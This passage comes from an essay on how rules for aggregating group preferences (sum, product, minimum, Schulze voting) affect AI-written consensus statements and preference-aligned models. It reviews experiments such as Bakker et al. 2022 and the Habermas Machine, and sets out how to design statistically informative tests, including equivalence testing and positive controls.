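Maxmin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the model trained on lopsided data. The gain is 2 to 8 points against the middle column, which is the fairer comparison because the maxmin reward models seem to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users. With 50 test prompts, a single win rate can be off by about 7 points by chance, so the fact that maxmin did better in all three pairs is more persuasive than any one of the numbers.

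The majority's win rate was also 0.5 to 2.4 points higher under maxmin than under the single reward model trained on 10-to-1 data. The likely explanation is that the single reward model was wrong about the minority, since at that ratio it correctly predicted only 42% of the minority's choices, which is worse than chance. If the two methods had instead chosen different points on the same Pareto frontier, the majority would have lost something when the minority gained. So some of the benefit, and perhaps most of it, comes from giving each group its own reward model. Isolating the effect of the maxmin rule would require training a second model on the sum of those same separate rewards.

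### The same scores under a different rule

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) makes a comparison of that kind, using 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and treating each country as a group. A small language model estimated the share of people who would choose each answer, and each country's score depended on how close the estimate came to that country's predicted shares. The training runs differed only in how they combined the countries' scores.

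Whether the model trained on the average or on the minimum made almost no difference. When training used one standard measure of distance between distributions, the model ended up 0.05 from the countries on average and 0.06 from the worst-served country either way. The researchers suggest that these surveys may make agreement between groups relatively easy, and they call for tests with more conflicting preferences.

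The follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), covered three small models and a second task, in which the model ranks the answers instead of giving shares. This table shows the worst-served country's score on the international surveys (higher is better).

| Model | Shares, trained on average | Shares, trained on minimum | Rankings, trained on average | Rankings, trained on minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
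| Gemma 2 2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.359 | **0.420** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.417 | **0.431** |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.706 | **0.786** | 0.353 | **0.409** |

With shares, the two larger models served the worst-off country equally well under either rule. For the smallest model, training on the minimum raised the average over all countries too, from 0.726 to 0.810, so training on the average had probably gone badly. With rankings, training on the minimum helped the worst-served country in all three models, but for Llama it lowered the average from 0.526 to 0.451.

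The tasks probably gave different results, despite using the same questions and countries, because shares can be blended. If half the countries favour one answer and half another, a model can give each answer a middling share and stay fairly close to everybody, much as a lottery fills a dent in the frontier. A ranking has to put one answer first, and the score rewards exact matches of position. A single text written for a group is more like a ranking, unless the writer can find wording that suits both sides.

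Srewa and colleagues also tested an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups that have scored badly so far in training. With this rule, the worst-served country in the Gemma model scored 0.843 on shares and 0.461 on rankings, better than with training on the minimum. Training only on the lowest score at each step ignores useful information in the other groups' scores, so maximising the minimum during training may not produce the highest minimum at the end. Another model predicted all these scores, and no people rated the outputs.

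Recent work on the product is harder to compare. *GTAlign* (2025) trained models on a Cobb–Douglas reward, which multiplies two scores after raising each to a power. This reward did better than a weighted sum, and the reported gain in welfare averaged 7.2% across tasks. But the two parties were the user and the language model itself, rather than a group of people who disagree. *TriAlign* (2026) does use the product across social groups, on the grounds that the average may favour majorities and groups the model already serves well. It adds a small constant to each group's score before multiplying, which can affect the result because the product depends on where zero is set. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses welfare earlier, to decide whose feedback to collect.

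The comparison most like choosing from a pool involves simulated agents that gather apples. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained agents under many settings and then selected one, either by total harvest or by Nash welfare. In a game called Clean Up, the setting with the highest total produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The setting with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, 4% fewer, but a far more even division, with a Nash welfare of 270.

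The product, or Nash welfare, did less well elsewhere. In another game, Commons Harvest, selecting on it made the agents equal by making them less productive, which the paper calls a failure of the metric. Within one family of Clean Up agents, those with the setting selected on Nash welfare harvested more apples in new runs than those with the setting selected on the total (1,710 against 1,405), but one agent still got nothing. This is the opposite of what the rules were meant to do, since the total should favor larger harvests and Nash welfare should avoid leaving any agent with nothing. The harvests varied so much between runs that luck may explain part of it.

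For the Indian health programme described earlier, Kim and colleagues plotted how three policies from one portfolio would affect mothers of different ages and education levels. Each policy favoured different groups, so the staff who choose a rule are also choosing which mothers to favour.

### Where the conflict came from

In the studies that found a clear effect, the researchers had usually selected or created the conflict. Moore and colleagues searched thousands of generated scenarios for the few in which the sum and the product disagree. Waterschoot and colleagues constructed groups with two camps or a lone dissenter, and those were the groups in which the strategies differed. Chakraborty and colleagues paired groups that wanted different things. The Pew surveys are the exception, since nobody chose their questions to set countries against each other. In that case, the result depended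 on whether the model could blend its answers.

It is reasonable to test only scenarios where the two rules disagree, because when they pick the same option there is no preference between picks to measure. But the size of the effect then applies only to those scenarios. Without charts, the product's pick led the sum's by 37 percentage points. In the generated set with finer scores, the rules disagree in about 17% of scenarios, so a lead of that size would shrink to about 6 points over the whole set. In the coarse set, where the published disagreement rate is below 1%, it would be about a third of a point.

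## Why did switching the rule change nothing in a consensus-writing experiment?

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues ran what appears to be the only experiment in which people rated AI-written statements chosen under each of the three rules. They changed only the rule, keeping the same writing model and reward model, and asked each group's members how much they agreed with the statements. No rule reliably scored higher than the others, even on the measure it maximises.

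### The comparison

The test was a small part of a study of 3,211 people in 746 groups. A language model expanded 152 handwritten questions into 3,500, such as whether to tax sugary drinks. The researchers removed the nonsensical, inflammatory or otherwise unsuitable ones by hand, leaving 2,922. Participants had five minutes to write an opinion on each question they saw, then waited while the system wrote and scored its drafts.

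Bakker and colleagues wanted the system to work with any rule in the α family. Once they had a first reward model, they drew values of α at random while collecting more training data. Participants rated two drafts from each pool of 16, each ranked first under a different α. The reward model therefore learned from winners under many degrees of inequality aversion.

To compare the rules, the system produced statements under the utilitarian, Nash and maxmin rules, and group members rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers then computed the average, product and minimum of each group's ratings, and counted how often one rule's statements beat another's, excluding ties. Comparing three pairs of rules on three measures gave nine win rates.

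The utilitarian picks should have beaten the maxmin picks on the average rating and lost to them on the lowest rating, and the Nash picks should have won on the product. None of this happened. Eight of the nine 95% confidence intervals included 50%, the win rate we'd expect by chance. The ninth pointed the wrong way, because the utilitarian picks beat the maxmin picks on the lowest rating. That could be luck. If the nine comparisons were independent and the rules made no difference, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one interval excluding 50%. (The comparisons share the same ratings, so the true chance is probably a bit lower.)

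### What the paper leaves out

The paper does not state how many people took part in this comparison. Its other evaluations account for 1,396 of the 1,687 people in the evaluation data. If the remaining 291 all took part, they formed between 58 and 73 groups. At four questions per group, that gives at most about 290 comparisons for each pair of rules.

In another experiment in the study, with 224 participants, statements from the 70-billion-parameter system beat those from a 1.4-billion-parameter version 59.4% of the time, with a confidence interval from 53.7% to 64.7%. If the rule comparison was about as precise, it could easily have missed a true win rate of 55%.

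The lowest rating is also harder to measure than the average. Bakker and colleagues excluded people whose two ratings of the same statement often differed widely, which left 1,164 of the 1,687 people in the evaluation data. The system had already used the excluded people's written opinions to choose statements. If exclusion was unrelated to people's views, the member maxmin was meant to satisfy was later excluded about 31% of the time.

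The paper also does not state whether all three picks came from the same 16 drafts. If they did, and the predictions were perfect, the maxmin pick could never have a lower minimum than the utilitarian pick. If each rule had its own pool, one pool might contain better drafts. In the earlier random model, with five members, perfect predictions and separate pools, the maxmin pick would have the higher minimum about two-thirds of the time if members' scores are independent, but only about 56% of the time if half the variance in scores comes from quality that everyone values. Errors in the predictions and the ratings would bring both figures closer to 50%.

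With a shared pool, the researchers could also have counted how often the rules chose the same draft. They don't report that count, so the experiment can't show whether the rules chose the same texts or different texts that people liked about equally.

### Did the utilitarian picks already satisfy the dissenters?

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the null result arose at least partly because utilitarian selection already raises the lowest ratings. Their main evaluation supports this. The utilitarian picks received higher ratings than single, unselected drafts from the same writing model, both on the groups' lowest ratings and on their averages.

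The effect also appears on questions where the group was split. The system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with (a rating of 5 or more) on 40.8% of these questions with utilitarian selection and on 31.9% without it.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. Four people answered the question "Should smoking be banned in the home?", and only member 3 wanted a ban. The table converts their answers to numbers from 1 to 7.

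| Statement | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian pick: no ban in the home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | **22** | **735** | **3** |
| Unselected draft: a ban if children are present | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 192 | 2 |
| Draft from a model without fine-tuning: a ban | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 108 | 2 |

All four members preferred the utilitarian pick to the unselected draft, so any rule in the family would choose it over that draft. Even member 3 preferred it, although the unselected draft supported a partial ban. Member 3 liked the third statement much more, but member 1's score for it was only 2. Of the three statements, the utilitarian pick has the highest total, the highest product and the highest minimum.

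A seven-point scale makes this pattern more likely. If four of five members rate a statement 6, together they can add only four more points to the total, while a fifth member who rates it 2 could add five. When most people already agree, winning over the dissenter is often the best way to raise the total.

In the random model, too, maxmin raises the lowest score only a little more than utilitarian selection does. With five members, 16 candidates and independent scores, utilitarian selection raises the lowest score about 72% as much as maxmin does. If half the variance in scores comes from quality that everyone values, the figure is about 92%. The two rules can then pick different texts quite often and still have similar average results.

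The explanation is plausible, but it accounts only for a close result, not for the utilitarian picks doing better than the maxmin picks on the lowest rating. That difference must have another cause, such as chance or errors in the predicted scores.

### How much disagreement was there?

Before writing their opinions, participants rated a statement of one side of the question, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." Bakker and colleagues counted a question as divisive for a group if at least one member agreed and at least one disagreed. By this measure, 50.6% of cases were divisive on familiar topics and 37.1% on topics the models had not seen in training. Part of the gap may come from group size, since groups had five members on familiar topics and four on new ones.

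In half or more of the cases, everyone with a view was on the same side, which left less for maxmin to correct. The rules can still disagree in these cases, because people who all oppose a smoking ban may differ over whether the statement should mention children. Even in the divisive cases on familiar topics, the utilitarian system produced a statement acceptable to everybody 40.8% of the time. That leaves about 30% of all cases in which the group was split and the utilitarian system's statement wasn't acceptable to everyone. If maxmin helped only in those cases, a 60% win rate there would average out to about 53% overall, which an experiment of this size probably couldn't detect.

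Bakker and colleagues reported their main results separately for divisive and undivisive questions, but reported the rule comparison only for all questions combined. The groups also formed as participants arrived online, so the split rate reflects ordinary differences among UK crowdworkers. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually homogeneous and that this raised agreement overall.

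### Drafts that were already good compromises

The writing model saw every member's opinion before it produced a draft, so it could balance them before any rule applied. When the researchers hid one or two members' opinions from the model, those members rated the resulting statements 0.47 points lower for agreement than the members whose opinions it had seen, but about the same for quality. Showing the model every opinion therefore gives the least satisfied member some of the protection we might expect from maxmin.

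Fine-tuning may have further reduced the differences between drafts. Bakker and colleagues trained the writing model on 3,880 statements that participants had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality. They ignored agreement ratings at this step to keep a variety of stances, and they shuffled the order of the opinions each time the model wrote a draft. However, 2,355 of the statements came from the second round of data collection. Participants in that round saw only statements that had already won their pool under some value of α, so the model was learning to write the kind of text that these rules select.

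The researchers didn't measure how much the 16 drafts varied, but fine-tuning raised agreement ratings more than selection did. On familiar topics, going from a model prompted with examples to the fine-tuned model raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49%. Adding utilitarian selection raised them by another 13%.

### How much did selection matter at all?

That 13% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.12 (standard error 0.047) in the paper's regression. On unfamiliar topics, the coefficient was 0.26 (standard error 0.071), or about 30% higher odds. Selection helped only slightly in both cases, which limits what any change of rule could achieve, because a rule affects the output only by selecting a draft. If choosing the draft with the highest predicted total is only slightly better than taking the model's first draft, ranking drafts by their lowest predicted score is unlikely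 to make a large difference.

Bakker and colleagues describe the effect of selection as similar to that of using their large model instead of the small one, which won 59.4% of the time. With perfect predictions and perfectly reliable ratings, the best of 16 drafts would beat a fresh draft 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of roughly 0.2 between the predicted and actual group averages would produce a 59% win rate.

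One likely reason for such a low correlation is that the reward model predicted people's ratings badly. It did better than six simple methods, such as always choosing the longer statement, but the second round of training improved its accuracy by only about 1%. Its training data also left out pairs of statements that a participant had rated within one point of each other, so it had little training in distinguishing statements with similar ratings. With predictions this poor, the utilitarian rule can do better than maxmin even for the worst-off member, as in the earlier calculation on scoring errors. This would fit the direction of the one reversed result, though the calculation predicts a difference much too small to detect reliably.

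Alternatively, the 16 drafts may have been so similar that people's ratings varied more between readings of the same draft than between drafts. In that case, even an accurate reward model could have detected little difference between them. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Weak selection seems to be the best-supported explanation, since it rests on measurements from the same system and would be enough to hide a difference between rules even in groups that disagreed sharply. If so, unfamiliar topics would probably have been a better test of the rules, because selection mattered about twice as much there. The paper doesn't state which topics the rule comparison used.

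### The Habermas Machine counts votes instead

DeepMind's next system, the Habermas Machine, used a voting method instead of any of the three rules. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The Habermas Machine drafts and scores statements in much the same way as the earlier system, but it then converts each member's predicted scores into a ranking and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, as if the members had voted.

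Like other Condorcet methods, the Schulze method picks the draft that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. Sometimes no draft does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares the chains of victories leading from one draft to another, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A finishes ahead of B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

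Tessler and colleagues wanted a method in which very similar drafts don't split the vote. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, they also wanted one that is hard to manipulate by voting strategically. Copies of a draft don't affect the three score-based rules, so vote-splitting was not a reason to abandon them.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay about the system, gives a better reason. The 2022 approach assumed that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's, which the essay calls questionable. It also notes that participants might exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option to gain influence.

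Rankings avoid that assumption because they leave out how strongly people prefer one draft to another. The Schulze method can therefore pick a draft that all three score-based rules would reject, as in the earlier example of texts X and Y.

The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no", then estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Members then criticized the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write new drafts. The minority's weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. The aggregation rule was the same in both rounds, so the increase probably came from the criticisms.

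The Science article tests versions of the system without fine-tuning or without the reward model, but it does not compare aggregation rules. The LessWrong explainer, which also draws on the article's supplement, reports that every election in the study used the Schulze method, including those where participants ranked the statements themselves.

Selection seems to have mattered more in the Habermas Machine than in the 2022 system. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, tests showed that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. Changing the rule might therefore have a larger effect in the Habermas Machine than it did in 2022. The essay suggests that developers could adjust the aggregation step to amplify minority voices, but this has not been tested in the Habermas Machine, and the 2022 comparison gives some reason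 to doubt that it would work. The essay also notes that the system prevented exact duplicates among the drafts but did nothing else to ensure that they were diverse.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison with people rating the results. Blair and Larson came closest when they included the Habermas Machine in their tests of maxmin search. Their version used the same language model as their other methods, with four drafts and one round of criticism. It gave the worst-off member an average perplexity of 9.67, compared with 6.35 for the maxmin choice from four drafts (lower is better). That favours maxmin over a simulated election, but the maxmin method selected drafts on the same measure that the test used, and the two methods also differed in the criticism round.

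*Balancing Act* (2024), a less closely related paper, applies the utilitarian, Nash and maxmin rules to a pool of reward functions written by a language model. It uses the rules to balance the separate clauses of a request rather than the preferences of different people.

Part of the question could be answered without a new experiment. Tessler and colleagues published their human feedback data, in which participants rated several statements for each question. Applying the three rules to those ratings would show how often the rules pick different statements and, when they do, how differently members rated those statements. Using the ratings directly would also remove the reward model's errors from the comparison, though not the variation in people's ratings.

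## What can a null result in such an experiment show?

An experiment that switches the aggregation rule can detect a difference only if five conditions hold. The pool must contain a real conflict between the members, the scores must reflect it, and the rules must then pick different texts. The members must also like those texts to different degrees, and their ratings must be precise enough to show it. If any condition fails, the experiment may find no difference, and the researchers can't tell from the null result alone which one failed.

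| Condition | How it can fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The pool contains a conflict | One draft is the best for everybody | Have members rate every draft in a small pool |
| The scores register it | The reward model predicts similar scores for members who disagree | Compare predicted gaps with rated gaps |
| The rules pick different texts | The same text wins under every rule | Count how often the picks differ |
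| Members like the picks to different degrees | The picks are paraphrases of each other | Have many groups rate both picks |
| The ratings detect it | There are too few cases, or people rate inconsistently | Include texts that should get very different ratings |

Several partial failures can together hide an effect. Suppose a reward model predicts that a dissenting member will like the maxmin pick one point more than the utilitarian pick. If the model's predictions vary as much as actual satisfaction but correlate with it at only 0.5, the actual gap will average half a point. If the two rules also select the same text most of the time, the average gap over the whole experiment will be much smaller.

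### How agreement between the rules dilutes an effect

Call one group answering one question a case. Suppose the rules pick different texts in a share d of cases, and the average difference in ratings there is Δ. In all other cases the group receives the same text under both rules, so the true difference is zero. The average effect over all cases is therefore

d × Δ + (1 − d) × 0 = dΔ.

Companies face the same problem when they test small changes to a website. In *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, Das, Lee and Sinha (2024) of Amazon consider an online shop testing a new model for ordering the photos on its product pages. On many visits, the old and new models would show the photos in the same order. Das and colleagues prove that the average effect equals the effect on the visits where the orders differ, multiplied by the average share of such visits.

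We can work out what this does to the size of an experiment by assuming some values. Let Δ be 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and let the difference between a group's ratings of the two picks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from case to case. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5% level. Those two choices contribute the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 to the standard formula for the number of cases:

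((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 71.

Seventy-one cases are enough if the two rules disagree in all of them. The researchers can find these cases by computing both rules' picks for many groups and asking for ratings only where the picks differ. They can also have every group rate both picks separately, even when the picks are identical. But then each rating has its own noise, and the groups with identical picks dilute the effect the researchers have to detect.

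| Disagreement rate | Average effect over all cases | Cases to screen to find 71 | Cases needed if every group rates both picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.195 | 180 | 460 |
| 17% | 0.085 | 420 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 7,100 | 700,000 |

The number to screen grows as 1/d, but the number to rate grows as 1/d², because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. The first rate comes from the random model with two members and 16 candidates, for the utilitarian and maxmin rules. The other two are close to the rates Moore and colleagues reported for the utilitarian and Nash rules on generated and existing data. None of the three rates comes from real AI outputs.

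In the 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues, each group answered four questions. At that pace, screening 7,100 cases with groups of five would take almost 9,000 people, nearly three times the number in their whole study. Rating all 700,000 cases would take almost 900,000 people. Their comparison of the rules probably had at most 290 cases. With that many, an experiment in which people rated every pick afresh would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the effect at a disagreement rate of 17%.

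These figures assume that the cases are independent. If a group's results on its four questions have a correlation of 0.1, the number of cases required rises from 71 to about 92.

### Leaving out the cases that can't differ

Researchers can avoid most of the dilution without discarding any cases by recording a difference of exactly zero whenever both rules pick the same text, instead of collecting two sets of ratings. At a disagreement rate of 17%, this reduces the number of cases needed from 2,400 to about 450. The method works only if both rules choose from the same pool, because separate pools would nearly always give the groups two different texts.

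Das and colleagues used a similar correction in a real experiment and reduced the standard error by 36%. Without it, they would have needed about two and a half times as much data for the same precision. Their main difficulty was the amount of computation, because a large shop would have to recompute the order of its photos for billions of visits a day, so they checked only a sample. For a pool of 16 texts, the researchers already have the scores, and applying a second rule to them takes almost no computation.

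Medical researchers sometimes randomise only the patients for whom two strategies would lead to different treatments. Matsui (2013), in *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine*, explains that a trial comparing doctors who use a genetic test with doctors who don't needs a very large number of patients, because many patients get the same treatment either way, which shrinks the average difference between the groups.

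The MINDACT trial avoided this when it tested whether a 70-gene test could help decide which breast cancer patients need chemotherapy. *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* reports that the trial enrolled 6,693 patients and randomised those whose genetic and clinical risks differed.

The formula dΔ also assumes that switching the rule has no effect when both rules pick the same statement. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that a change to a website can affect what people do on days when they don't encounter it. Similarly, if a group works through several questions, a member who felt ignored by the first statement might rate the second one more harshly, even if both rules would have picked it. Analysing only the first question for each group, or comparing whole sessions, would deal with this.

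### "Not significant" does not mean "equivalent"

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. If not, either the difference is negligible or the experiment was too small to detect it. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76–85% of the articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding treated it as evidence of no effect.

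No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but one can show that it is probably too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, called two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest effect of interest, for example 0.25 rating points. The equivalence range then runs from −0.25 to +0.25.
2. Test whether the data are compatible with a true difference of −0.25 or lower.
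3. Test whether they are compatible with a true difference of +0.25 or higher.
4. If both tests reject their hypothesis, conclude that the difference lies within the range.

At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.

The next table applies the method to four imaginary experiments with the same standard deviation of 1.5.

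| Cases | Observed difference | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.20 to 0.30 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | Yes | Not shown |

The observed difference is the same in the first two experiments and significant in neither, but only the second experiment is evidence that the rules perform about equally well. In the first, the standard error is 0.15, so the observed difference is two standard errors above −0.25 but only 1.3 below +0.25. Both distances would have to be at least about 1.65 standard errors to provide that evidence. In the third experiment, the difference is real but too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give examples of all these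 outcomes except the last, and offer a free online calculator for the tests.

By Lakens's formula, a paired experiment needs about 77 cases for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±0.5, and about 310 for ±0.25, if the true difference is zero. If the experiment can use only cases where the rules disagree, and they disagree 17% of the time, the researchers would have to screen about 1,800 cases to find those 310.

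### How small is too small to matter?

The conclusion depends on the range, so the researchers have to justify the range they choose. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with lower back pain mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line, and they start to describe themselves as "slightly better" rather than "equal" when their rating changes by 9 millimetres. Researchers could do the same for statements by asking people to rate two and then say whether one is better. The smallest effect of interest would be the gap in ratings at which people start to call one statement slightly better.

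When nobody knows how large an effect would have to be to matter, Lakens suggests falling back on the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. He describes a replication of a study on whether seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The replication's researchers set the limit at 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The average judgments were 5.25 and 5.22, and with 184 participants the researchers could reject any difference larger than the limit. This shows that the original study was too small to study the effect properly, but a difference of 0.3 points might still matter to somebody.

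Researchers should also set the range in advance, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends for computing research. Otherwise they could widen it until their result fell within it. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) quotes a warning that a claim of this kind is "almost certain" to succeed if the range is lenient enough.

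After an experiment ends, researchers can still report the narrowest range that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, does this with more than 11,000 paired trials. For the first two experiments in the table, the narrowest ranges are ±0.30 and ±0.17. Readers can then decide whether differences of that size matter.

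Researchers comparing aggregation rules should also specify which cases the range covers. Suppose they decide that an average difference of 0.1 points is negligible. If the rules disagree in 17% of cases and differ by half a point in those cases, the average difference is 0.085, so with a large enough experiment the researchers would conclude that the rules are equivalent. The groups for which the rules disagree would still see a difference five times the limit. The researchers should therefore test equivalence within the cases where the rules disagree and report the disagreement rate separately.

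### Would repeating the experiment help?

A second null result from an equally small experiment would add little. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, re-examined 15 null results that a large cancer biology project had tried to replicate. The project counted 11 of them as successful replications because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. Researchers can nearly always meet that standard by making the repeat small. Pawel and colleagues instead tested for equivalence, using a generous range of 0.74 standard deviations either way, and only four of the 15 pairs passed. Most of the rest were inconclusive.

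Pawel and colleagues also used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. Only one pair had a factor above 3 in both studies. A Bayes factor depends on the effect size chosen as the alternative. The first experiment in the table had 100 cases and an observed difference of 0.05. That result is about 85 times as probable if the true difference is zero as if it is 0.5. But it is exactly as probable if the true difference is 0.1 as if it is zero, so it gives no reason to prefer either of those two values.

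### A more informative experiment

A better test would start with one pool per case and apply all three rules to the same scores. The researchers would record each rule's pick, whether the picks differ, and the predicted gap between them on the sum, the product and the minimum. They would then know how often the rules disagree before anyone rated a statement. If the rate were 1%, they would need a much larger experiment or a different pool.

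The researchers would then show members every case in which the picks differ and a random tenth of the others. With 420 cases and a disagreement rate of 17%, that is about 71 disagreement cases and 35 others. In the 35, members would rate the shared pick twice without knowing it, which measures how much ratings vary when the text stays the same. Because the researchers know what share of each kind they selected, they can still work out the average over all 420.

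Two studies of AI models go further by picking the most revealing disagreements. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, compared eight language models by choosing the instructions to which two models gave the least similar answers. They also penalised instructions that resembled those already chosen, so that people wouldn't keep judging the same kind of failure. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, similarly compared ten reward models on the ten cases where each pair disagreed most. The resulting ranking differed substantially from that of a standard benchmark.

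This approach finds differences efficiently, but it can't show how large they usually are. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the reward models agreed with a judge model in 25% to 92% of their selected cases. The average was 50%, because when two reward models prefer opposite responses, one of them must be wrong. A figure of 25% therefore doesn't mean that a reward model is usually wrong. For aggregation rules, the largest predicted gaps are also the most likely to contain large prediction errors. A random sample of the disagreement cases is a better basis for estimating Δ.

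### Planting a conflict

The experiment also needs some cases where the researchers know there is a difference to find. In its guidance on control groups in clinical trials, the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls a trial's ability to tell a more effective treatment from a less effective one "assay sensitivity". A trial demonstrates this ability when it finds a difference, but otherwise it generally provides no direct evidence of it, because two drugs also look alike if neither worked in that trial.

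According to the guidance, researchers can sometimes infer sensitivity from earlier trials of similar design that regularly found an effect. No such history exists for experiments that switch between these aggregation rules on AI-written statements, so an experiment needs its own positive control. The researchers could form some groups of five that split four to one on a question, then add two statements to the pool. One would fully support the majority, and the other would offer the dissenter a real concession that the majority could accept.

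This control can test the conditions in two stages. First, the researchers choose the two statements and ask the members to rate them. About 20 groups are enough if the lowest rating is expected to differ by a full point. If the dissenters don't rate the concession higher than the majority's statement, either the ratings are too noisy or the concession wasn't a real one. Second, the reward model scores the whole pool, and the researchers check whether maxmin picks the concession and the utilitarian rule picks the majority's statement. If the members' ratings differ as planned but the rules don't pick these statements, the problem is probably in the reward model's scores.

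Moore and colleagues also deliberately built conflicts into the scenarios they used to compare the sum with the product. But they gave participants the scores, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward model could have produced those scores.

### Splitting the results

An average over all groups can hide an effect in some of them. The MINDACT trial compared outcomes with and without chemotherapy in patients with a high clinical risk but a low genetic risk. After five years, the share who had survived without the cancer spreading differed by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant. A later analysis in *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* split these patients by age. Among those aged 50 or under, chemotherapy was associated with a significant benefit of five percentage points after eight years, while older patients had no benefit.

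For aggregation rules, the obvious way to split the groups is by how divided they are, since the type of group made such a difference in the restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues. The finer measure that Bakker and colleagues used in their test for divisive questions would work here. They took the share of members who agreed with one side of the question, ignoring neutral answers, and doubled its distance from one half. A group of five scores 1 if everyone is on the same side, 0.6 if it splits four to one, and 0.2 if three to two. The four-to-one groups are particularly interesting because maxmin gives a lone dissenter far more weight than the utilitarian rule does.

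Splitting the results by type of group requires more data. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a half-point effect within one type takes 71 disagreement cases. Showing that the effect is half a point larger in one type than in another takes about 140 disagreement cases of each type. The researchers should also choose the split in advance, because with enough ways of dividing the groups, one will show a difference by chance.

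Researchers should also report more than one measure, because the average rating can stay the same when some members gain and others lose. If a switch to maxmin raises a dissenter's rating by two points and lowers those of the other four members by half a point each, the average doesn't change.

### What a convincing null would establish

Suppose a large experiment meets all these requirements, detects the planted conflicts, and still finds no important difference in the ordinary cases. What this result shows depends on the disagreement rate. If the rules picked the same text in 99% of cases, the choice of rule rarely matters for that kind of pool, population and rating scale. If they often picked different texts but the ratings of those texts were equivalent, the choice often changes the wording the group receives without changing how much its members like it.

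In both situations, a developer who serves similar groups with the same system could reasonably choose a rule for other reasons, such as simplicity. The result would not carry over to a system that writes more varied drafts, to a more divided population, or to a reward model with a different scale. In those cases, the developer would have to count the disagreements again, which requires the scores but no new ratings.

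A null result also wouldn't show that the rules are morally equivalent. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what to do when one person's gain is another's loss, and we can't learn which of them was right from an experiment in which that rarely happens. Even if the rules rarely selected different outputs, a minority that lost out in most of those cases would have good reason to object to the rule used, however small the average effect.
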